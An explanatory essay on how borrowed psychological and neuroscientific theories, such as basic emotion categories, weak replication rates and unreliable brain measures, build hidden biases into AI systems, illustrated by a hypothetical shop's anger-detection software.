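# Hidden biases that enter AI systems through the psychological and neurophysiological models their designers use

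## How a theory of mind or brain becomes part of a learning system

A learning system is a computer program that derives its rule from examples instead of following one a programmer wrote. Many of these systems deal with people. Some estimate moods from faces or score job applicants for personality, and others predict what viewers want from their clicks. To build any of these, designers need some account of how minds work, and they usually borrow one from psychology or neuroscience.

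If the borrowed theory is wrong, or holds only for the people researchers tested it on, the error passes into the system. A hidden bias is a systematic error, or a skew against some people, caused by a psychological or neuroscientific assumption that the designers built in without stating or testing it.

### A shop system that flags angry customers

A hypothetical chain of shops wants software that processes its camera video and alerts staff when a customer is angry. The designers collect a few thousand short clips, pay annotators to label what each customer feels, and train a model to label new video in the same way. Each step is ordinary practice, and a psychological claim can enter the system at six points.

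The annotators choose from a label scheme, a fixed set of categories that they, and then the model, may assign, such as angry, happy, sad, afraid, disgusted, surprised and neutral. Using this scheme assumes that feelings fit these categories and that an onlooker can tell the right one from a face. Without an "unclear" option, an annotator has to pick one of these labels even for a customer who is tired, embarrassed and slightly annoyed. Psychologists dispute the science behind such lists. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) proposed replicating the findings behind attempts to give machines human values, and named theories of emotion as a contested area to start with.

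The designers then choose which signal to measure. To save computation, they crop each frame to the face and discard the sound, which is reasonable if anger shows in the face. But people may also recognize anger from a voice, or from seeing a card reader reject the same card for the third time. If so, the designers have removed this evidence before any learning starts, and in the cropped frames someone frowning at small print looks much like someone who is angry.

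The system is supposed to detect anger, a construct that nobody can observe directly and that people infer from indicators. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which brings measurement theory from the social sciences into computing, gives socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending as other examples. It warns that computing researchers tend to treat a construct and whatever they use to measure it as the same thing. The shop's managers probably care about customers who are about to shout at a cashier, or who will never come back. Choosing a passing feeling of anger as the target instead adds another theory, about what anger leads people to do.

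The system may keep learning after installation. When an assistant responds to an alert and approaches a customer, the software records what the customer does next to learn which customers wanted help. To infer what people want from their behaviour, it needs a human model, which is an assumed rule linking what a person wants to what the person does. The shop's rule might be that anyone who stays and talks to the assistant wanted the assistant to come. But customers might also stay and talk because they are polite or because they can't leave a queue.

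The fifth point is the objective, the quantity that training increases or decreases. If the designers train the system to reduce the minutes of visible anger per day, they have assumed that visible anger reflects how badly the shop treats people, and a customer who hides their anger counts as a success.

Last, the designers evaluate the model by counting how often its output matches the annotators' labels on clips kept out of training. In doing so they treat the labels as the truth about what customers felt, so they assume the claim behind the label scheme a second time, at the stage where somebody might have noticed it.

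### Skewed data and prejudiced designers

Systems also treat people unfairly for reasons that involve no theory of mind, and one way to distinguish these cases is by what would fix them. If the shop's clips include few dark-skinned customers, the model may do worse on them because it had fewer examples, and more clips should help. If a designer distrusts teenagers and quietly lowers the threshold for flagging them, someone has to remove that rule. Neither fix removes a hidden bias, which comes from the designers' theory of mind or brain. A fair team could gather a million more clips from around the world, but if its annotators put the same seven labels on the same cropped faces, the larger data set would still contain the original assumption.

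Discussions of the subject often blur the difference between bias from psychological theories and bias from skewed data. *Whose bias gets coded?*, an opinion article by Lakshmi, Mohan, Reeja and colleagues (2025), argues that AI developers take psychological constructs from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies and apply them to everyone. Yet skewed data accounts well enough for two of its examples. Amazon's abandoned recruiting program, which marked down résumés that mentioned women's clubs, reproduced a pattern in past hiring data, and Lakshmi and colleagues grant that this is not a psychological mechanism as such. The other example is a face recognition system in Detroit that misidentified Black people more often than white people. They link its errors partly to the belief that emotions look the same everywhere, but matching a face to a name requires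 no theory of emotion.

The categories overlap in one case, when the theory itself was tested on a skewed sample. If psychologists tested a theory of facial expression mainly on students at American universities, inspecting the shop's clips will not reveal that skew.

### Why high test accuracy leaves the error in place

In a hypothetical case with only two labels, angry and not angry, a model matches the annotators on 95% of the clips that the designers set aside for testing, and the annotators were right about the customers on 70% of those clips. In practice no one knows the second figure, because no one asked the customers. The model is then right about the customers on between 65% and 75% of the clips, depending on whether it disagrees with the annotators where they were right or where they were wrong. If the annotators were right only 55% of the time, the reported accuracy would still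 be 95%. Raising it to 99% would make the model reproduce the annotators' mistakes more exactly.

Social scientists distinguish reliability from construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach recount an example of an unreliable measure, a statistical model that rated teachers by their pupils' test scores. It gave a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is said to measure. An unreliable measure cannot have much validity, but a highly reliable one can still capture the wrong thing. The shop's software may give the same clip the same score every time, and two annotators who trained on the same guide may agree on nearly every face, even if the label "angry" picks out people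 with heavy eyebrows.

Validity is a matter of degree, and supporting it takes several kinds of evidence. One kind is agreement with other measures of the same construct, though Jacobs and Wallach warn that this can mislead when the measures share a flaw. COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in American courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also count arrests, but the agreement would give "a false sense of security", because arrest records include false arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest. The shop would have the same problem if it compared its product with a rival's that used the same seven labels.

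A better check compares the measure with something that played no part in it. Some American health programs that offer extra care to the sickest patients chose them by predicting their future medical costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Jacobs and Wallach discuss, compared one model's predictions with patients' actual health, which the model did not use. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy, because people with poorer access to care have lower costs for the same needs. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. Treating cost as need is an economic shortcut rather than a theory of mind, but the mistake has the same structure, and testing how well the model predicted costs could not have exposed it.

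A language model that labelled the shop's clips from the annotators' guide would be cheaper than human annotators and perhaps more consistent, but every label would still reflect the guide's theory of emotion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same concepts of validity and reliability to large language models that developers use to judge other systems' output.

### How sure the system has to be

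The shop also has to decide how probable anger must be before the software sends an alert. It cannot decide this from video alone, because the choice depends partly on a value judgment about which errors are worse, and for whom.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) made the classic case that science is full of such choices. He argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more assurance that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. His argument does not rely on the easier points that scientists pick their topics according to their values or that they are only human. Carl Hempel later called the chance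 of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

For the shop, a few lines of algebra turn this into a rule. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the principle: predict whichever class has the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a customer is angry, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing an angry customer (a false negative), and let correct decisions cost nothing. An alert does harm only if the customer is not angry, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Staying silent does harm only if the customer is angry, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The alert is the cheaper option when

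(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and dividing by the bracket gives the rule:

flag when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed case as 4, the shop should flag any customer whose probability of being angry is above 0.2. If both errors count equally, the threshold is 0.5. For a hundred customers who each have a 0.3 probability of being angry, flagging everyone produces about 70 false alarms, for a total of 70, while flagging no one misses about 30 angry people, for a total of 120. The shop should therefore flag them all, even though each is probably not angry. With equal weights, the totals are 70 and 30, so it should flag none of them.

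The shop could set its threshold too low by treating correct alerts as free. If every alert takes staff time worth 1, whether or not the customer is angry, a correct alert saves 3 rather than 4 and the threshold rises to 0.25. Elkan criticizes a similar mistake in a well-known set of loan data, whose cost table charges a bank differently for turning away good and bad borrowers, though the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. The shop's errors also affect different people, since a missed case falls on the cashier and a false alarm falls mostly on a customer whom staff approach for no reason she can see.

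A designer who never considers how bad each kind of error is still ends up choosing a threshold. Standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy, which Elkan notes amounts to a threshold of 0.5 when there are two classes. That threshold is right only if the two kinds of error are equally bad.

A well-chosen threshold also doesn't protect the shop from a bad theory of emotion. The rule requires the probability that the customer is angry, but the model estimates the probability that an annotator would have clicked "angry". If the probability of an "angry" label is 0.3 for some group of customers but the probability of anger is only 0.1, the software will flag all of them, at an expected cost of 90 per hundred customers, compared with 40 if it flagged none.

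### Whether designers can leave the values to others

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey disagreed with Rudner about the scientist's job. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more assurance that the batch is safe than a veterinarian deciding whether to inoculate a monkey. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch cannot meet both needs, but the physician and the veterinarian can each use the probability that it is safe.

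The proposal suits software rather well. One manager may want to send an assistant to offer help, where a false alarm does little harm and 0.2 is a sensible threshold. Another may want a guard to escort people out. If she judges a wrongful removal nine times as bad as a missed case, her threshold is 0.9. Reporting the probability that someone is angry lets each manager apply their own threshold, which a single "angry" flag does not. Elkan likewise recommends learning the probabilities first and then accounting for how harmful each kind of error is.

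Rudner anticipated the objection and answered that reporting a probability of p already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted two other difficulties. His account requires a satisfactory theory of probability, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation.

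A more damaging reply concerns where the probabilities come from. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists run inductive risks well before they accept or reject a hypothesis, when they choose methods, classify data and adopt background assumptions. Her evidence comes from slides of female rat livers from a study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978, in which rats received dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists classified the same livers at least twice more, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the tumour counts differed each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not readily agree even with new categories that specialists had designed to be clearer, so they settled classifications by majority vote.

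A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then set limits too loose to protect the public. One who calls every borderline slide cancerous will raise some false alarms, and industry may pay for needless rules. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but they could recognize the slides from high-dose rats because the livers showed visible poisoning. Their judgments shaped the counts and therefore any probability that a scientist might report. Douglas concludes that officials who later use the results cannot weigh these risks, because they never learn of them.

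The annotators' guide has the same effect in the shop. Suppose that out of 1,000 clips, 100 clearly show fury and another 100 are borderline. If the guide's rule is to choose "angry" when in doubt, the borderline clips will be labeled angry instead of not angry, and a model that fits the labels well will report a high probability of anger for faces it would otherwise have scored near zero. A manager who receives only the probability can change her threshold, but she can't work out from it how annotators were instructed to label borderline clips.

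This does not make every technical decision a moral one. Douglas exempts cases where the chance of error is negligible or where a mistake would affect nothing outside the research, and she insists that wanting a claim to be true is no argument for it. How far this reasoning applies to machine learning is still disputed. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, objects to the assumption that values enter only through the data and the final decisions, since it leaves out the choices designers make in between. A common argument is that any data set fits many different models, so values must decide among them. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, finds some versions of this argument too quick, because designers often have good, purely evidential reasons for preferring one method. He still agrees that putting those reasons into practice brings in value judgements. That more modest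 conclusion is enough for the shop's case, since whoever wrote its guide had to decide one way or the other about the borderline clips.

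## How reliable the borrowed findings are

A designer who borrows a theory from psychology also relies on the experiments behind it. One way to check an experiment is to replicate it, which means testing the same claim again with new evidence. SCORE, a program funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, did this on a large scale. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

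The teams tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in psychology, economics, education and other fields. They used the original materials where they could and registered a peer-reviewed plan before starting. A claim counted as replicated if the new result showed the original pattern and was statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated. Another 24 gave a significant result with the opposite pattern, and nearly all the rest showed no clear effect.

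Some papers contributed several claims, which may stand or fall together. If each paper counts once, the rate drops to 49.3%. Psychology alone comes out almost the same, at 28.4 of 58 papers, or 49.0%. (The fraction arises because a paper with two successes out of three claims counts as two-thirds of a success.)

The usual benchmark before SCORE was the Open Science Collaboration, a group of researchers who in 2015 repeated 100 experiments from three leading psychology journals. According to *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results*, 97% of the original studies had reported a positive result, but only 36% of the replications did. The first three Many Labs projects, in which many teams ran the same studies on different groups of people, found significant effects in roughly 60% of 51 cases. SCORE and the Open Science Collaboration chose their papers differently,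 so the rise from 36% to 49% is not a sign of progress. Psychology may well have improved since 2018. Journals have tightened their rules on sharing data and code, and the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) suggests that newer papers might do better, but SCORE's sample stops too early to tell.

### Why the effects shrank

The effects were also much weaker in the replications. Researchers often measure the strength of a relationship with a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one rises in perfect step with the other. The median r was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other, so the typical share fell from about 6% to 1%. In psychology, the median r fell from 0.29 to 0.11.

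Suppose the designers of the shop's software read that impatient customers pace up and down. If half of all customers pace and half are impatient, labelling everyone who paces "impatient" and everyone else "patient" will be right for a share (1 + r)/2 of customers, where r is the correlation between pacing and impatience. That share is 62.5% with the original median of 0.25 and 55% with 0.10, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

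Much of this shrinkage could come from how journals choose which results to publish. In a study of 100 people, r has to reach about 0.20 to be significant. If the true value is 0.10, every significant result from a study of that size will be at least about twice that. Tyner and colleagues looked at every result in a subsample of 200 papers and found that 89.6% were significant. Because they picked only positive results to replicate, they expected some decline even if the original researchers had done everything properly. Small replications are a less likely explanation, since the typical one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

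### Why the criteria disagree

Statistical significance is only one test of whether a replication succeeded. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen tests, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the test. To show how this can happen, the table applies five of the tests to a hypothetical pair of studies with the project's median values. The original has 206 participants and an r of 0.25, and the replication has 545 participants and an r of 0.10. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that fit a study's data.

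| Criterion | Result for this pair | Papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies combined show a significant effect in the original direction | Pass (combined r about 0.14) | 74.8% |
| The new effect is within the range to expect, given the sampling error of both studies | Narrow pass (range 0.09 to 0.39) | 51.2% |
| The replication alone is significant in the original direction | Pass | 49.3% |
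| The new effect is inside the original study's 95% confidence interval | Fail (interval 0.12 to 0.37) | 38.6% |
| The original effect is inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | Fail (interval 0.02 to 0.18) | 28.6% |

Combining the studies is a lenient criterion because it counts the original evidence again, which was selected for being positive. The confidence-interval criterion is strict, and even a replication with a much larger effect than the original counts as a failure. If the shop only wants to know whether pacing goes with impatience at all, statistical significance is enough, but if the software turns pacing into a probability, the criteria that compare effect sizes are more relevant.

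Results can also change when different analysts use the same data. For each of 100 papers, SCORE asked at least five analysts to answer the original question from the original data, using the methods they thought best. The Center for Open Science reports that 74% of these analyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% found an effect of nearly the same size.

Most designers cannot rerun the experiments they rely on, but they can ask people who know the field whether a finding is likely to replicate. Human forecasts of replication, collected by two methods, were correct 76% and 78% of the time. Three automated methods that teams developed for the program were not consistently effective.

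### Brain measurements

Designers who use brain data face these problems too, often with far fewer participants. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used data from around 50,000 people to study how differences between brains relate to differences in mental ability and mental health. In their main analysis of 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01 in size, and the largest that was replicated in new data was 0.16.

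A typical brain imaging study has about 25 participants. With so few people, the 99% confidence interval extends 0.52 on either side of the estimated correlation, so two research groups can easily find strong correlations in opposite directions by chance. When Marek and colleagues drew smaller samples from their data, about 5% of associations replicated with fewer than 500 people, and 25% with nearly 2,000. Using a stricter significance threshold made matters worse, because in a small sample only a badly inflated correlation can pass it.

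Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that smaller samples can be enough for models that combine signals from many parts of the brain. Marek and colleagues' own data partly support this. Combining many connections raised the best correlation with crystallized intelligence, roughly a person's acquired knowledge, from 0.16 to 0.39 in new data. But even with about 2,000 people, such models did much better on the data used to build them than on data from other people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, examined study design, which researchers can change as well as sample size.

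Brain scans pose another difficulty because they need a great deal of processing before anyone can interpret them. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same fMRI scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team used its normal methods to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way.

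For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result. For each of three others, only 5.7% did, and for the remaining five the share was between 21.4% and 37.1%. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. At least four teams confirmed each hypothesis, so a designer who read a paper by one of those teams could have borrowed any of the nine.

The underlying brain maps agreed better than the yes-or-no answers. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the maps, they found a significant consensus on active regions for most hypotheses, which is a good reason to run several analyses and compare them. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, have since published the results of 24 typical analysis procedures on 1,080 people, so that others can trace which choices affect the results. *Successful reproduction of a large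 EEG study across software packages* shows that agreement is also possible in a related method, electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

### Scoring one person from a brain scan

A system that scores individuals needs a reliable measure. Researchers check the reliability of brain scans by scanning people twice and calculating an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. For two scans the version that Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, used on their own data is

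ICC = (B − E) / (B + E)

where B reflects how much people differ from one another and E how much their scores shift unpredictably between sessions. If B is 7 and E is 3, the ICC is 0.4. Values below 0.4 count as poor.

Elliott and colleagues combined earlier research on fMRI during tasks such as matching faces or gambling for small rewards. The average ICC was 0.397 across 77 sets of results that included every ICC the researchers had calculated, but 0.705 across 13 sets that included only values above some minimum, another case of selection making results look better. The team then examined 11 common tasks in two newer data sets of people who had repeated the whole scan, and found ICCs between 0.067 and 0.485. These samples were small, with 45 and 20 people.

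Low reliability also hides real relationships. The expected observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If anxiety and a brain response truly correlate at 0.30, and the reliabilities are 0.4 for the brain measure and 0.8 for the anxiety questionnaire, the expected result is 0.30 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.17.

The tasks do activate the brain. The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, is more active on average when people look at emotional faces than when they look at geometric shapes, and this group result is robust. But it doesn't show that a person whose amygdala responds more strongly than someone else's on a given day is more sensitive to threats. A designer who turns a group result into a score for each user needs separate evidence that the score is stable.

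Cheaper behavioural measures are sometimes more reliable than brain measures. In *The YOUth cohort study*, researchers gave people an inhibition task, which tests the ability to hold back a response. The behavioural measurements had an average reliability (ICC) of 0.85, while the brain measurements from the same task averaged 0.44 and 0.52.

### Who took part in the studies

A finding can replicate every time and still not apply to a system's users if every replication recruits the same kind of participant. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) made this problem famous in *The weirdest people in the world?*, which gave WEIRD samples their name. They cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialized countries, home to about 12% of the world's population.

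One example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. American students usually offer close to half and often refuse low offers. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, players offered about a quarter on average and almost nobody refused. Researchers could replicate the American result in their own laboratory for decades without discovering this difference. If designers took that result for human nature, their negotiating program would overestimate how often Machiguenga players refuse low offers.

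Findings don't always vary much between populations. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 findings with samples from 36 countries and territories. About half replicated, and the results differed little between WEIRD samples and the others. A WEIRD sample is still a reason to test a finding on the people a system will serve, but the result can't be predicted from the sample alone.

### Findings that hold up

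Half of the psychology papers in SCORE did replicate, and Tyner and colleagues warn against treating the failures as proof that the originals were wrong. A replication can miss a real effect by chance, or differ from the original in a way nobody realized was important. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* similarly argues that the failure to confirm earlier links between personality and brain connections calls for caution with the statistics, but does not show that no link exists.

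Some results are about as secure as any in the behavioural sciences. People take longer to name the ink colour of the word "red" when it is printed in blue than when it is printed in red, and generations of researchers have found this Stroop effect. The main patterns behind prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose under risk, also held up in a large international replication. In neuroscience, Marek and colleagues point out that small samples have produced many well-replicated links between brain and behaviour, for instance in studies of brain injuries or of the same people before and after a treatment. Such studies tend to have larger effects and more reliable measurements than studies that compare one person's brain with another's.

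So the overall replication rate is a poor guide to any one finding. A designer who knows nothing else about a psychology paper from those years can reasonably start from 49%, but direct replications of the finding should count for far more.

### What each failure does to a system

If a borrowed finding is false, the damage depends on where it enters the system. Suppose pacing has nothing to do with impatience. If the shop's designers use pacing as one input among many and ask customers whether they were impatient, the model will learn to give pacing little weight. But if the guide tells annotators to label everyone who paces as impatient, the model will learn the false link almost perfectly and score well on the test.

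An inflated effect is harder to notice because the system still works a little. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 3 and a missed customer as a loss of 2. The software should then flag anyone whose probability of being impatient is above 0.6. With the published correlation of 0.25, 62.5% of pacing customers are impatient, and the software should flag them all. If the true correlation is 0.10, only 55% are impatient, and it should flag none of them. For every hundred pacing customers, the total loss is then 135 if the software flags everyone and 110 if it flags no one. The shop would be better off without the alerts, even though the theory is correct that pacing customers are more likely to be impatient.

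When a finding holds only for some groups, average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose the link holds for nine customers in ten, and the software is right about 80% of them. The remaining tenth grew up where people pace for other reasons, and the software is right about only half of them. Its overall accuracy is 77%, which looks like a slight loss, but that loss falls entirely on one group. The shop could detect this by comparing the software's output with customers' own reports, separately for each group.

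Researchers can replicate a finding many times and still disagree about what it means. Tyner and colleagues note that an original study and its replication may share a faulty measure and so produce "replicable, but misinterpreted, outcomes". Polyvagal theory, for example, connects heart rhythms to feelings of safety, and physiologists who agree on the heart measurements still dispute their interpretation. In the shop's case, pacing might correlate with high scores on an impatience questionnaire in every country where researchers test the link, while critics argue that the questionnaire really measures worry. If the critics were right, staff would hurry customers who needed reassurance.

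## Emotion categories used as labels for faces

The labels in the shop's guide come from basic emotion theory, the view that a few emotions are universal and that each has a characteristic expression and bodily response. The American psychologist Paul Ekman made the theory famous with a list of six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The shop's designers used his list and added "neutral". Supporters of the theory disagree about which emotions are basic, but van Heijst and colleagues (2023) report a consensus on at least five, which don't include surprise.

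Much of the early evidence came from people in different cultures matching the same faces to the same emotions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes a related test with the Fore, a remote people of Papua New Guinea. Researchers read them short stories and asked them to show how their faces would look if they were the person in the story. American students then watched videos of nine of the Fore participants and picked one of six emotions for each pose. The students chose the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness and 51% for anger, where guessing would give about 17%. Their results for surprise (27%) and fear (18%) were not reliably better than guessing.

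### From a face to "angry, 87%"

To record facial movements as data, researchers often use the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides them into numbered action units, each a visible movement of one muscle or a group of muscles. Lowering the brows is action unit 4, raising the upper eyelids is 5, tightening the eyelids is 7 and tightening the lips is 23. Coders train for many weeks to recognize the units. FACS describes these movements without assigning emotions to them.

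Basic emotion theory enters AI systems through the recipes that translate facial movements into emotions. One common recipe for anger combines action units 4, 5, 7 and 23. Researchers who share the theory still disagree on the details, and one study across five cultures found that the international core of an angry face includes only 4 (lowered brows) and 7 (tightened eyelids). A system using that shorter recipe would label a customer angry if she frowned and narrowed her eyes to read small print.

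The designers also need example images. They can ask people to pose an angry face and label each picture with the emotion they asked for, or they can collect pictures and ask annotators what each person feels. Posing produces tidy data, but it records what people believe an angry face looks like. Barrett and colleagues compared two studies of posed faces, which together covered seven countries, with studies of spontaneous faces, and found that the posed faces matched the recipes much more closely.

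The theory also enters through annotation. When people in industrialized countries choose an emotion from a short list, their answers show moderate to strong agreement with the theory's predictions. When they can use any word, agreement is weak to moderate. Studies since 2008 that let people in remote societies answer freely have not supported the predictions at all. An annotation guide with seven labels works like the short list, so designers will see more agreement among their annotators than the faces alone would produce.

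A classifier then learns to predict the labels. Some systems detect action units first and apply a recipe, while others go directly from pixels to labels. Systems that skip FACS still depend on the theory, because the labels are based on it. Detecting the movements is also harder outside the laboratory. Software agrees with expert FACS coders more than 90% of the time when faces are posed, well lit and facing the camera. In a 2017 contest, the accuracy of 38 algorithms trained on a million images dropped below 83% on less controlled pictures. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed movements and false detections, was below 0.65.

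To produce the percentage, a typical classifier gives each label a score, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total so that the shares add up to 100%. Suppose "angry" scores 3.7 and the six other labels score 0. Since e^3.7 is about 40.4 and e^0 is 1, the share for "angry" is 40.4 / 46.4, or 87%. If every score were ten points lower, the share would still be 87%. The calculation only compares the labels with one another, so a face that fits none of them can still get a high percentage for "angry".

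Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, separate three questions that researchers tend to confuse: what faces people make when they feel something, how accurately others read those feelings, and how others respond to the look of a face regardless of what the person feels. A classifier trained on annotators' labels learns an answer to the third question, so a score of 87% for anger is the probability that an annotator would label the face angry, not the probability that the person is angry.

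### How often people make the predicted face

For a scowl to reveal anger, people would have to scowl often when angry and seldom when not, and the pattern would have to hold across situations and cultures. Barrett and colleagues call these requirements reliability, specificity and generalizability. By "reliability" they mean how often people make the face when they feel the emotion, not whether a measure gives the same result twice. They also require validity, meaning good evidence that the person is in that emotional state. Following earlier researchers, they treat a frequency of 70% or more as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

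In most measurements, people usually don't show the facial expression predicted for the emotion they feel. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined studies of all six emotions. It found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for full expressions coded with FACS, or roughly 13 predicted expressions in every 100 emotional episodes. The average rose to 0.23 when partial expressions and other coding systems were included. The average correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted face was 0.30.

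The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. For posed faces the order is nearly reversed, with surprise among the most consistently posed emotions and disgust among the least. A designer who tested a surprise detector on posed pictures could get excellent results, even though surprise is the emotion that faces indicate least reliably.

Studies of real events have found similar problems. Researchers filmed judo fighters who had just won a match and looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and crinkles the eyes. Many people regard it as the sign of genuine happiness. In one sample 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, and in another 25 of 119 did. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

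Researchers know less about specificity because most studies don't report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion. This rate matters a great deal to the shop because most of its customers are not angry.

In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied 604 published photographs of well-known actors performing detailed scenes rather than responding to simple prompts such as "you feel very sad". In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. Volunteers rated the emotion in each written scene, and experts coded the faces with FACS. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity.

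Other volunteers rated the faces either alone or with the scene. When they saw both, their ratings depended more on the scene than on the face. This counts against the shop's decision to crop the video, since the frames no longer show the card reader rejecting the card. However, the actors were performing for a camera, so the study shows how skilled actors portray anger but not how often angry people scowl.

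All this research has a circular problem. To find out whether angry people scowl, researchers must first know who is angry, and no bodily measure can yet identify anger. They usually ask the participants or rely on their own judgment of what a situation should make people feel. In one early study, babies scowled when an experimenter took away a cookie, and the researchers labeled the scowls anger. Years later, members of the same team concluded that such faces showed general distress.

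### A weak signal or a large effect

In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) draw the opposite conclusion from the results of Durán and Fernández-Dols. They point out that the association is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the combined effects that earlier reviews had reported across personality and social psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded studies comparing the same person at different moments from their main analyses, and did not count studies of amusement as studies of happiness. They expect that including these studies would make the effects larger.

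Measurement error also gives their position some support. If reports of emotion have a reliability of 0.6 and codings of the face 0.8, a true correlation of 0.43 will appear as about 0.30 under the formula for unreliable measures given earlier. Those reliabilities are illustrative, but neither measure is perfect, so the true correlation is probably stronger than the published one.

Much of the disagreement is about what "reliably" should mean. If it means that feelings and facial expressions go together more often than chance would predict, a correlation of 0.30 is good evidence, and Witkower and colleagues are right that psychologists would welcome it in most other fields. A product that labels individuals needs a much stronger correlation. If half of a shop's customers were angry and half scowled, a correlation of 0.30 would let the shop classify 65% of them correctly, compared with 50%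 for a coin toss. Even the corrected correlation of 0.43 would give only about 72%.

The argument over exclusions also matters more for some products than for others. Some people scowl much more than others, so comparing a person with their own usual face should remove a lot of noise. Software that watches one driver for months could make that comparison. The shop sees most of its customers for only a few minutes, which is too short to learn what their faces usually look like.

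### What a scowl tells the shop

Barrett and colleagues describe the step from a smile to happiness as a reverse inference, because it runs from an observed signal back to an unseen mental state. The inference depends on how common the state is, as well as on how often it produces the signal. Bayes' rule combines them. For a customer who is scowling,

P(angry | scowl) = P(scowl | angry) × P(angry) / P(scowl)

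where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that 5% of customers are angry, that 35% of angry customers scowl, and that 10% of the others scowl too, because they are concentrating or the lights are too bright. The 35% is generous, since it is the highest average for any of the six emotions in an earlier analysis that Barrett and colleagues cite. The other two figures are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them.

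Among 2,000 customers, 100 are angry, and 35 of these scowl. Of the 1,900 who are not angry, 190 scowl. So 35 of the 225 scowling customers, or about 16%, are angry.

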